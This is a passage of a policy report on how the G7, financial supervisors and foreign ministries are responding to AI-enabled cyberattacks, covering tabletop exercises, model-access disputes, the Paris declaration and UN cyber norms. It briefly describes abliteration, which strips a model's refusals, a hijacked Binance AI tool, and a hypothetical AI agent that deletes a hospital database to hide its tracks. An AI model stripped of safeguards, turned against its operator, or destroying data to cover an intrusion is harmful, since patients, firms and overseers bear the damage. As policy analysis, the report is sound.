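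He advised banks and their technology suppliers to prepare for attacks that disrupt many firms at once (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*). They should be able to restore critical systems from "bare metal", by rebuilding them on empty machines without trusting anything the attacker may have touched. Martin compared this with a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite the data on banks' hard drives. Restoring the systems could take years, and people who no longer believed their account balances might rush to withdraw their money.

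Bailey also pointed out that many countries have no safeguards for the development and release of advanced models, and he asked governments to make closing this gap a priority. Financial authorities have little power to do this themselves. The FSB cannot compel governments or companies, and it promised only to look at what it could do within its mandate.

In October the FSB sent the G20 its final sound practices for the responsible adoption of AI, according to *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026). The practices cover how financial firms themselves use AI, so they address only part of what Bailey had warned about.

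### The decision in Bangkok

The G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met again on 15 October, in Bangkok, during the IMF's annual meeting. By then, hackers had attacked large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people, reportedly with advanced AI tools (Colliander, 2026, *AI-attacker mot banker ökar*). The same article, from a Swedish business paper, cites an IMF finding that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely had time to close a vulnerability before attackers exploited it. That share had risen by 20 percentage points in a year.

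The next day, Katayama announced that the ministers had approved the idea of tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, after their deputies had discussed it. In these exercises, officials talk through an invented crisis. Colliander quoted a Reuters report in which a Japanese finance ministry official said the authorities would simulate AI-driven attacks, check their existing procedures against them and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial institutions might take part, depending on the scenario.

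The Financial Times described the plan in bolder terms, as simulated AI attacks on the largest banks. Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, compared the exercises to the stress tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. This comparison overstates the plan. In a stress test, a supervisor calculates how much capital each bank would have left after the same imaginary recession and can require it to hold more. A tabletop exercise mainly tests the officials, and it involves neither scoring the banks nor trying to break into their systems.

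Officials had not announced a date for the exercises when EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) appeared on 17 October, and they appear not to have announced one publicly by early December. The scenario and the list of private participants also seem to be undecided. It is unclear whether the Cyber Expert Group will run the exercises as part of its long-term strategy, although it would be the obvious choice.

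| | April 2024 | May 2026 | AI tabletop exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Large-scale attack on financial infrastructure and firms in all G7 countries | Large-scale attack across all G7 countries | AI-driven attacks, no details yet |
| Participants | 23 financial authorities and private firms | Four kinds of financial authority, number not public | Financial authorities, possibly private institutions |
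| Purpose | Better communication and coordination | Test of improvements from earlier work | Check of procedures and revision of crisis manuals |
| Public results | None apparent | None apparent | No date announced |

The planners could start from the hypothetical scenarios in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), published by the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. An AI exercise would differ most from the earlier ones if it required officials to deal with a model's developer, for example by requesting the attacker's logs from a company in another country. If only financial authorities attend, they may just rehearse the 2024 scenario with a faster attacker.

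### Whether finance is ahead

Finance is arguably the most advanced G7 track on AI-enabled attacks, mainly because of the powers its members have at home. In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the British Treasury told regulated firms to strengthen their handling of vulnerabilities, oversight of suppliers and ability to recover, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*. Most companies are free to ignore similar advice from the cybersecurity agencies, but a bank's supervisor may check whether it has followed the guidance.

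Sweden is outside the G7 but applies the same EU law on digital resilience in finance as France, Germany and Italy, and its experience shows how such checks work. Colliander reported that the Swedish supervisor examined 50 financial firms and found in May that many did not meet the law's requirements. The failings included weaknesses in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans. The rules were already in force when the supervisor found these gaps, which shows that legal duties alone do not make banks ready. In September the supervisor began a closer review of the firms' defences against advanced AI, including visits to the firms.

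Supervisors may not need new laws to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks. *When machines attack* found that financial authorities were mostly tightening existing rules on cyber risk and resilience instead of writing separate ones for AI. That approach is quicker, and it fits the British finding that most attacks still exploited familiar weaknesses. It may work less well against the next generation of attacks. MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System* reported that the ESRB had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, and that it expected frontier models to favour attackers in the short to medium term.

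The group's other strength is repeated practice. No other G7 track appears to have publicly reported a comparable series of cross-border exercises. The officials who took part in 2024 and 2026 have at least had the chance to learn who their counterparts are, and shared payment systems give them a reason to stay in contact. Banks lose money within hours when a large counterparty stops paying, whereas cybersecurity agencies have to persuade hospitals, factories and town councils that an attack elsewhere concerns them.

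Financial authorities are weakest in dealing with AI companies. A bank supervisor can order a bank to patch its software but usually has no such authority over the developer whose model found the flaw, or over whoever released an open-weight model that the attackers used. The authorities also depend on others for access to the models for defence. Katayama had to negotiate with the United States so that large Japanese banks could use models such as Mythos. In Japan, she set up a working group of 36 entities, including banks and the central bank, with input from the US government, according to *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* (Okasaka, 2026). The Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, complained in Bangkok that only a few countries hold the technology while the whole world could suffer from it, Kommersant reported. *When machines attack* also identifies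 this dependence as a risk, because the effects of a single provider's failure or change of policy could spread across firms and countries.

The financial authorities are ahead in supervision and rehearsal, which outsiders can see less of. Their published work is not clearly ahead. The Cyber Expert Group's seven questions are much less specific than the 50 fields that the cybersecurity agencies drew up for the SBOM for AI.

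There is also no public evidence that the exercises shorten the response to a real attack. Such evidence would be hard to get, because large cross-border attacks on banks are rare and no one can rerun a crisis without the training. The authorities could still give the same kind of scenario to teams with and without earlier practice and compare how long each took to share a warning. After a real incident, such as the South Korean attacks, they could publish when each foreign supervisor learned of it. Until they release such data, the case for the exercises depends on the reasonable assumption that people who have rehearsed a crisis together handle the next one faster.

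## Leaders and digital ministers: from the Evian summit to a possible high-level group

Bank supervisors have little authority over AI developers, and most G7 governments leave policy on them to a digital or technology ministry. The G7's digital ministers discussed AI security in May 2026, the leaders took up frontier models at their Evian summit in June, and the ministers discussed AI security again in October. In October the ministers also considered a dedicated high-level group to link the G7's separate cyber groups, but they have not decided to create it.

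### The digital ministers in May

The G7 digital and technology ministers (2026) adopted a joint declaration in Paris on 29 May, two days after the cybersecurity agencies adopted theirs. They made secure AI the first of four priorities and wrote that AI systems "may be misused by malicious actors" to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities.

In response, the ministers promised only to "initiate discussions" on improving the "comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks". Such a framework sets out how a government or company judges the harm a model could do, so two countries with different frameworks can reach different verdicts on the same model. The ministers wanted the OECD and government institutes that test AI to join the talks. They committed to starting the talks under the French presidency but set no deadline for finishing them.

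The ministers gave attackers' use of AI part of one sentence in a text that also covers small businesses, energy use and children's safety online. They mentioned AI agents once, in a passage on the resources the digital sector consumes, where they noted a French policy paper on how organisations adopt agents. Their plans on synthetic content are more practical. National experts would continue to exchange methods for detecting it, partly to prevent fraud, and might contribute to a free French tool that combines several detectors. This could help a company that receives a faked video call from its director.

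The ministers also called AI openness "a cornerstone of technological leadership and innovation". They asked for clearer terms for how open a model is and for clarity about managing the risks, but did not discuss what to do when attackers run an open-weight model. By November the NCSC was reporting that some attackers ran such models because doing so was cheap.

### The leaders at Evian

The leaders met from 15 to 17 June and addressed frontier AI in a text on the economy, the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the Cyber Expert Group to "enhance information sharing and identify best practices", with the qualification "as appropriate". They also encouraged "further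 dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and relevant institutions in existing G7 groups".

The leaders' request to the Cyber Expert Group repeated the two tasks Katayama had announced in May, but officials can use such a request to move a subject up a crowded agenda. The finance ministers' approval of AI tabletop exercises in October is consistent with the request, although no public document seems to show that one led to the other.

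The sentence on dialogue between agencies and other groups is closer to what the digital ministers later discussed. But in June the leaders named no one to organise that dialogue and did not ask for a report on it. They referred to "potential risks" and "recent developments" in the passage but did not mention cyberattacks. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement as partner countries.

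### The dispute over access to American models

Leaders at the summit also faced a more immediate problem. Anthropic had released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, then cut off its users' access to both on 13 June. The company said the US government, citing security, had demanded that no foreigners have access, according to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), a Danish article that draws on Reuters. Anthropic may have withdrawn the models instead of restricting them because a developer can block connections from abroad but cannot easily tell whether a user in the United States is a citizen.

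iTnews reported in *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* that Mythos's skill at finding flaws in code worried cybersecurity experts. The American demand makes sense if the main danger is that a hostile state gets the model. But a bank in Frankfurt or a software maker in Osaka could use the same model to find its own flaws before an attacker does, so for them the withdrawal removed a defensive tool four days after its release.

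The dispute sharpened an existing argument. European governments wanted checks on American dominance in AI, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). AI executives had come to the summit to argue that frontier AI needs global rules. Li (2026), in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power*, observed that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was conciliatory. She pointed out that Europe and the United States rely on each other's technology and have connected financial systems, so both gain if companies can safely use the best models.

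The leaders discussed a compromise, a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The idea does not appear in their statement on growth. To make it work, the governments would have to decide whether a partner is a country, an agency or a single bank, and what it must do to keep the model safe. They would also have to decide how much notice Washington gives before it withdraws access, because a security team that builds its patching around a model cannot replace that model quickly.

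Foreign users regained at least some access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used Mythos 5 in a July test, according to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). In November Anthropic released successors to both models. But the terms on which the American government relented do not seem to be public, and the G7 appears not to have adopted a trusted partners scheme. Governments probably still have to negotiate access one by one, as Katayama did for Japan's large banks.

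### What the International Network could measure

The government testers the ministers wanted in their talks belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name about a year later. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy were represented only through the EU.

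The members run joint tests to find out why institutes get different results from the same model. In 2025 they published an exercise on AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. Results depend heavily on the details of the test. If the British institute gave an agent 40 practice break-ins and allowed ten attempts at each, it might record 24 successes, while the Japanese institute, setting the same tasks but allowing one attempt at each, might record nine. A minister who saw only the totals might think the two had tested different models.

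If the institutes used common rules for the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of computing power, they could give the G7 a measure of hacking ability that is comparable across countries. If they repeated the tests on every important new model, officials could see when a freely downloadable model matches the hacking ability that caused alarm in a closed model some months earlier. The cybersecurity agencies could then warn companies before attackers start using the downloadable model.

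The network cannot supply evidence about actual attacks, because its tests show what a model can do under set conditions, not who is using it or how often. Such tests would not settle how much of Japan's jump in reported data leaks was due to AI. The institutes can download an open-weight model, but for access to a closed one they depend on the developer and, as became clear in June, on the developer's government.

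### The October chair's statement

In September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked with international counterparts about creating an organisation to deal with AI safety, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The headline of L'Écho de Laval's *Le G7 travaille à mettre en place un organisme* (2026) presented the G7 itself as working on the new body. Canada does not seem to have published a proposal for the body's members, budget or powers.

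Four weeks later, on 20 October, the digital ministers met online. France chaired, and the other six G7 countries, the EU and the OECD took part in the session on AI security. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined only for a separate session on protecting young people. The French chair then issued a statement on the security of frontier models. Japan's communications ministry published a provisional Japanese translation, and Akinai based a detailed account on it. The English wording here is therefore translated from Japanese.

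Some of the risks arise from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The others come from malicious people who use a model for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. The misuse risks are almost the same as those in the May declaration. Loss of control is new, since the only risks from the models themselves that the ministers mentioned in May were design flaws and vulnerabilities.

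The ministers discussed measures that developers could take at every stage of a model's life, including before release. The chair wrote that G7 members need a coordinated and "convergent" approach to understanding, identifying and sharing information about the risks of frontier models and incidents involving them. This approach matters more for AI-enabled attacks than the developer measures do.

Convergence requires less of governments than a common rule, because each can keep its own law as long as the results are compatible. For example, France might require a report when an AI agent breaks into a power company, while Canada requires one only if the attack causes an outage. If both used the same definition of an intrusion and the same scale of severity, their officials could still compare cases. The chair's statement does not appear to contain such definitions, a deadline for writing them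 or a rule on who would receive the reports.

The chair also favoured existing institutions over new ones. The chair's list of useful work includes that of the International Network, international and European standards bodies and the OECD's working party on AI governance, as well as the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire for developers run by the OECD. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. Akinai noted that relying on existing institutions suits Japan, which launched the Hiroshima process in 2023 and would have to compete for influence in a new organisation. Japan's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to work with the other members and the OECD on risk assessment and information sharing.

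### Four channels and a possible fifth

A footnote to the statement lists four existing G7 channels. The last column of this table is an inference from their members' ordinary work.

| Channel | Members or track | What it could contribute after an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Digital track | Contacts with AI developers, knowledge of AI law |
| Cybersecurity Working Group | National cybersecurity agencies and centres | Technical traces, advice on repairs |
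| Cyber Expert Group | Financial authorities, including finance ministries and central banks | Effects on banks and payments |
| Ise-Shima Cyber Group | Foreign affairs track | Diplomatic contacts, views on a state's responsibility |

The members considered several ways to improve coordination among these channels. One was a dedicated high-level group, which could also act when a serious frontier AI development moves quickly and affects several fields at once. According to Akinai, the chair wrote only that the members had been able to consider such options. The group has no publicly known mandate, chair or membership, and "high-level" could mean ministers or senior officials.

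A hypothetical case shows what the group might do. On a Friday evening, someone publishes an open-weight model that can break into a popular remote-access product. By Saturday morning, cybersecurity agencies see machines across Europe scanning for that product. Two banks have gone offline, and a foreign ministry suspects a state is responsible. The company that trained the model is talking only to its own digital ministry. Each G7 channel could alert its members, but none has all of this information. A high-level group could put one senior official from each government on a call within hours and agree who contacts the developer and what to tell the public.

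A fifth body may not help. Each government could gather the same information at home, and if its ministries do not talk to each other, a G7 call will not fix that. Akinai similarly said that Japan would need an arrangement across ministries before it could take part effectively. The leaders' sherpas also already link the tracks, but they cover every subject from trade to Ukraine, and few are likely to know which questions to ask about an AI model.

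Senior people also know less about the technical evidence than the agencies below them. If the group's members may not pass on confidential reports from companies, they will be exchanging only public information. The group is therefore easier to justify for quick decisions in a crisis than for routine exchange of evidence, which the Cybersecurity Working Group could do better if its members agreed on rules for sharing it.

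The G7 appears to have announced no decision on the group by early December. France and Japan discussed AI security again on 5 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026). It was one of four subjects in their first bilateral talks on information technology in almost two years. The two governments can continue such talks under any G7 presidency, but they cannot set up a G7 group on their own.

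### The Paris declaration of 9 November

In November, President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting of governments, companies and researchers outside the formal G7. About 50 people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part, many by video. Anyone could sign the resulting declaration.

Canada and France were the only G7 countries to sign at first. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists the governments of Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed. A day later, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, bringing the number of G7 countries to four. Germany, Italy, the United States and the EU were still not listed, although a German company, Black Forest Labs, and an Italian one, Domyn,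 had signed.

The wording also differs slightly between versions. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification to that list.

The signatories went further than the G7 ministers on some aspects of information sharing. They called rapid alert systems "essential" and wanted to build them on existing arrangements for responding to cyber incidents. They also saw value in a common classification of incidents and in sharing "timely information on serious cyber and AI control incidents" among governments and companies. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, which may hold logs of attackers' activity, whereas the G7's own cyber groups have no AI developers as members.

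The wording becomes more cautious where the signatories would have to set something up. They agreed on the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" and what its scope could be. They named no host or contact points for the alert system and set no date.

The declaration also covers abliteration, a way of altering a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests. An attacker can do this to any downloaded model. The developers who signed acknowledged the risk and the importance of addressing it without losing the benefits of open models, but did not commit to a particular safeguard. They did promise shutdown mechanisms for models within their control, but these would not work on a copy on an attacker's own computer.

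*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair on enforcement, since nobody can penalise a signatory that fails to report an incident. A voluntary alert system could still be useful if the companies with the best logs used it, and in that case the gaps in the list of signatories matter more than the lack of penalties. Google, Meta and China had not signed, according to Stanciuc.

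France did not join an earlier call, made on 21 September by leaders from more than twenty countries, for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. The Paris declaration lists a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", probably the same text, among the efforts it builds on. Because several overlapping declarations are open at once, a government can support AI security in general without accepting the same commitments as other governments.

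### The American position and the 2027 presidency

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussion, but the United States did not sign. It has supported some G7 work on AI security, since it joined the May declaration and the June statement and was represented at the October meeting. The texts it accepted left members free to choose their own measures, and in May the ministers specified a "pro-innovation approach". The Paris signatories, by contrast, promised "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" overseen by national authorities and wanted the law to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage.

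President Donald Trump's remarks that month fit this pattern. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

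The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027 and could block the high-level group without a veto by leaving it off the calendar. A group with a broad mandate for AI safety, like the organisation Solomon had in mind, looks unlikely under this presidency, but one limited to attacks on banks, power grids and government networks has better prospects. The FBI was warning of such attacks in December, and the US Treasury has said it wants practical cooperation through the Cyber Expert Group. Both forecasts rest on public remarks, and American policy on AI shifted more than once during the autumn.

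Governments that want more than this may turn to the G20. After the Paris meeting, Britain said it wanted to take international norms on AI there in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). Britain will chair the G20 that year, so it can put them on the agenda. Because China and Russia are members, the G20 is a better place to negotiate general norms, but a much worse one to exchange evidence about state-backed hackers.

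### The Rapid Response Mechanism as a precedent

The G7 has created a lasting group for a cross-border threat before. At the Charlevoix summit in Canada in June 2018, the leaders set up the Rapid Response Mechanism to coordinate their response to foreign threats to democracy. It has dealt mainly with disinformation and other foreign interference. Each member names a contact point, who exchanges information and analysis with the others. Observers include Australia, New Zealand and NATO.

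The mechanism has lasted largely because Canada's foreign ministry runs a permanent coordinating unit for it, whoever holds the presidency. The unit keeps the files, organises the exchanges and maintains contacts in each capital. In 2022 Canada budgeted 13.4 million Canadian dollars over five years to renew and expand the mechanism. By then it had survived the American presidency of 2020, when the leaders' summit was cancelled because of the pandemic. A mandate from the leaders also helped, because later presidencies would have had to explain why they were dropping the mechanism.

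The proposed high-level group has neither advantage so far. The idea comes from a chair's statement by digital ministers, and no government has publicly offered to host the group. If Canada, Japan or another member supplied even a few staff, the group would depend much less on the priorities of the country chairing the G7. The OECD could perhaps do the same job, since it already supports other G7 work, but it would need rules for handling confidential reports about attacks.

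The mechanism's achievements are harder to establish. The members have exchanged analysis for years and published joint reports on threats to democracy, but the clearest public results come from Canada's own unit. In August 2023 it exposed a campaign on the Chinese platform WeChat that had spread false claims about Michael Chong, a member of parliament, and judged it highly probable that the Chinese state was involved. The disclosure gave Chong and the public a specific warning, but it does not show that the G7 exchange made the discovery possible or that the campaign's organisers changed their behaviour afterwards. In 2024, six years after the mechanism began, the leaders were still asking for a framework for responding collectively.

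Evidence of disinformation is also easier to share than evidence of an AI-enabled intrusion. Much of it is public, because a disinformation campaign has to reach readers, and an analyst in Ottawa can send screenshots to Rome without asking a company's permission. Most evidence of an intrusion is private, so a high-level group would need agreed rules for handling it from the beginning, and its members would have hours rather than weeks to use it.

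The mechanism also shows that a group can survive while a member contributes less. In April 2025 the US State Department closed its office for countering foreign information manipulation, a natural partner for the Canadian unit. Canada could keep the network running but not replace that office's work. A group on frontier AI would be even more exposed to such a change, because most leading developers are American and their government can influence what they share with foreigners.

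## Foreign ministers: attribution and norms of state conduct

Attribution means finding, or publicly stating, who is responsible for a cyberattack. When a government is responsible, foreign ministers usually help decide whether to accuse it publicly and how to respond. Foreign ministries also negotiate norms, which are shared expectations of how states should behave. The norms for cyberspace are political commitments, so a state can ignore one without necessarily breaking the law.

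G7 diplomats have worked on attributing cyberattacks and on norms of state conduct since 2016, relying mainly on eleven norms that a UN expert group agreed in 2015. These norms leave open what a country should do when a foreign attacker uses an AI model run by one of that country's companies.

### The Ise-Shima Cyber Group

The diplomats' forum is the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, one of the four channels that the digital ministers considered linking in October. The G7 leaders decided to create it at their summit in Ise-Shima, Japan, in May 2016. It first met in October 2016 under Koichi Mizushima, Japan's ambassador for cyber policy, according to the G7 Research Group's *G7 Ise-Shima Cyber Group (ISCG)*. The delegations discussed international law, norms, help for less experienced countries, and confidence-building measures. One such measure is exchanging emergency contacts, so that one government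 can ask another about an incident before assuming the worst.

The group's agenda followed principles that the G7 adopted the same year. In them, the G7 countries held that existing international law applies in cyberspace and that a state may defend itself against an armed attack carried out through cyberspace. They also called on all states to be guided by the UN experts' 2015 report. The Cyber Policy Portal, a UN research institute's database, reproduces the principles.

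In Lucca, Italy, in April 2017, the G7 foreign ministers adopted a declaration on responsible state behaviour. Security Affairs' *G7 DECLARATION ON RESPONSIBLE STATES BEHAVIOR IN CYBERSPACE*, by a member of the group that worked on the proposal, describes the declaration's norms as voluntary, non-binding and intended for peacetime. They include the UN's eleven norms and one against stealing trade secrets to help a country's own companies. The news site MeriTalk reports that the ministers also said a state cannot avoid blame by working through a proxy.

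The leaders' interest then faded. The CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, counted 19 uses of "cyber" in the 2016 summit declaration, four in 2017 and one in 2018. Diplomats continued to work on the issue, and in a chair's report the G7 partners stressed the need to involve companies, academics and civil society in work on cyberspace (G7, 2018).

In April 2019, the foreign ministers met in Dinard, France, and launched an initiative to share lessons on putting the norms into practice. In their communiqué, they promised to counter North Korea's malicious cyber activities and to prepare better for threats from Russia. They encouraged China to keep its earlier commitments, according to Digital Watch's *G7 foreign ministers adopt the ‘Dinard Declaration on the Cyber Norm Initiative’*. The initiative produced a five-page synthesis of best practices, the G7's *Cyber Norm Initiative*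 (2019). It covers only some of the UN recommendations, and the G7 does not seem to have checked publicly whether its members improved afterwards.

In June 2024 the leaders were still accusing China and vowed to "disrupt and deter" persistent malicious activity from there, according to Defense One's *G7 nations tell China to ‘act responsibly’ in cyberspace* (2024). It is hard to point to an attack that the group's work prevented, but repeated accusations do not prove that the norms are useless, because nobody can count the attacks that a government decided against.

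### The declaration of November 2026

The foreign ministers met in Paris on 9 and 10 November 2026 and adopted a 12-page statement, according to *G7 Foreign Ministers Adopt Statement Addressing Ukraine* (2026). The statement renewed their concern about North Korea's cybercrime and theft of crypto assets, according to a summary of the whole text by the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. *G7 Foreign Chiefs Vow to Cooperate over N. Korea's Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that on the first day the ministers stressed the need for coordinated responses to North Korean cyberattacks. Japan's foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, said they had confirmed their cooperation on measures against the theft of crypto assets. The published accounts do not describe any specific measures.

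North Korea's foreign minister, Choe Son-hui, rejected the statement two days later. Her reply was about nuclear weapons, according to IANS's *North Korean FM slams G7 nations' call for denuclearisation* (2026).

Italy had asked for a discussion of attacks closer to home. Its foreign minister, Antonio Tajani, said on 7 November that pro-Russian hackers had published his personal data on the dark web, and he linked this to Italy's support for Ukraine. *L’allarme all’ordine del giorno del G7* (il Giornale, 2026) reports that the hackers belonged to the group NoName057(16), which had also published data on Rome's chief prosecutor and the head of Italy's cyber police. Tajani wanted a common front against hybrid warfare, which combines cyberattacks with methods such as sabotage and disinformation (Modica, *G7, Tajani invoca unità contro guerra ibrida*, 2026).

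But he was careful about attribution. Asked about Moscow's role, he replied, "If I had proof of Russian government involvement, I would say so" (AsiaOne's *G7 ministers to discuss recent cyber attacks, Italy says* (2026)). Investigators can often identify a group from its methods or because it boasts about the attack. To show that a government gave the orders, they may need intercepted messages or a source inside that government, which few governments want to reveal.

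The ministers gave malicious hybrid activities a separate heading in the declaration. In the part on Ukraine, they also welcomed projects under the Tallinn Mechanism, which donor countries use to coordinate civilian cyber aid to Ukraine and which Italy currently chairs, according to the text published by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office. This is some of the most practical cyber cooperation in the document, and Ukraine can report whether the aid arrived.

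Britain had found that Iran was involved in another incident, on 27 September at RAF Fairford, an air base in England. The ministers "recognized" the British attribution, which is weaker than making the accusation themselves. An ally can sign such a statement without having seen all the evidence.

The declaration criticises China by name only for supporting Russia's war and for its activities near Taiwan, according to 日本時事新聞. It therefore does not accuse China of cyberattacks, although the leaders had done so two years earlier. The public record does not explain the change.

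The ministers addressed frontier models under a separate heading. They acknowledged the models' scientific and economic benefits, but noted that hostile states and other malicious actors could misuse them for cyberattacks, crime, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They intended to continue the discussion through the Hiroshima AI Process and other channels. The passage closely resembles what the digital ministers had written in May. As summarised, it contains no new norm and does not mention the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, whose members would be the obvious people to draft one.

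### The theft from Binance

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. Before the end of the month, the FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, its name for certain North Korean hacking activity, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The FBI had already blamed TraderTraitor for the theft of about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025.

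AI seems to have played a limited part in the Binance hack. Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the hack followed months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of a Binance AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, considered the hijacking the only new element and thought the other steps needed no AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026).

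The theft still fits a broad definition of an AI-enabled attack, since an AI system did some of the attackers' work, but it is much better evidence of North Korea's persistence than of what AI agents can do. A hijacked company tool also calls for different precautions than an agent that breaks in by itself. Binance could have limited what its tool was allowed to do, but a norm on the misuse of frontier models would probably have made little difference.

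The Bybit theft also shows why fast attribution can be useful. The FBI published the addresses of the digital wallets that held the stolen money and urged other exchanges to block transactions from them. A G7 agreement on how quickly exchanges must act on such a list would be the kind of concrete measure that Motegi's remarks left out.

### The eleven UN norms

Experts from twenty countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on the norms in 2015. The UN General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by their report.

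| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information about an incident, including the difficulty of attribution |
| (c) | Not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts |
| (d) | Cooperate against online crime and terrorism |
| (e) | Respect human rights online, including privacy |
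| (f) | Not intentionally damage critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
| (g) | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help when another state's critical infrastructure is under attack |
| (i) | Keep supply chains secure and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools |
| (j) | Encourage responsible reporting of vulnerabilities and share remedies |
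| (k) | Not attack other states' computer emergency teams or use their own for attacks |

Under norm (c), a state should not knowingly allow others to use its territory for internationally wrongful acts. Such an act breaches one state's legal obligations to another, so an ordinary online fraud does not automatically count. The word "knowingly" limits the norm further. In 2021, a UN expert group explained that a state that is aware of such an act, or receives notice of it in good faith, should take reasonable and feasible steps to stop it. The experts did not expect governments to monitor everything on their networks. They also said that a notice does not by itself make the recipient responsible for the attack.

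Norms (f) and (g) cover critical infrastructure, and the 2021 report specifically mentions medical facilities. Norm (f) applies to deliberate damage or disruption. Shutting down a hospital's computers would clearly fall under it, but quietly copying its files might not. AI agents make this distinction harder to apply. If a state orders an agent to copy patient records and the agent deletes a database to hide its tracks, the state may argue that it never intended the damage. The victim could answer that anyone who sends an unpredictable agent into a hospital's systems accepts that risk, and the norms do not settle which of them is right.

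Under norm (h), a state under attack can ask another for assistance, or ask it to stop harmful activity coming from its territory. Governments have had a UN directory of contact points for such requests since 2024. Requests for evidence through the courts can take months, so the norm helps little against a fast attack unless the contact point can reach someone with the power to act the same day.

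Norm (j) supports what security researchers call responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the maker first and allows time for a fix. Governments do not always report the flaws they find, because their intelligence agencies use some of them. The US National Security Agency kept a flaw in Windows secret for years, and its tool for exploiting the flaw leaked. In May 2017 attackers built the tool into WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. As AI models find more flaws, governments will have to decide more often which to report.

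The UN working group in which all member states discussed these norms ended in July 2025. Its members agreed by consensus to replace it with a permanent mechanism, which started work in 2026. The mechanism has regular plenary sessions and two thematic groups, one of them on building countries' capacity. States had already noted in the old working group that AI could make attacks faster and better targeted. As of early December 2026, the mechanism does not appear to have published agreed guidance on AI-enabled attacks. It works by consensus, so a state accused of such attacks can block a text about them.

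### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a military hacking unit in state A opens an account with an AI company in state B under a false name. The unit uses the company's model to run an agent that breaks into a hospital's network in state C and begins encrypting the hospital's files, and surgeons cancel operations as a result.

A has broken norm (f), and hiring a criminal gang to do the same would not excuse it under the Lucca declaration. Under norm (g), C should have protected the hospital, but its failure does not justify the attack. B did not attack anyone, but it may have to act, depending on what it knows.

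At three in the morning, the company's software flags the account for scanning a hospital's network, but no employee will look at the alert until nine. The company now has a suspicion, while the government of B knows nothing about it. It would be hard to argue that B is knowingly letting someone use its territory, since a private company's knowledge does not automatically count as the state's.

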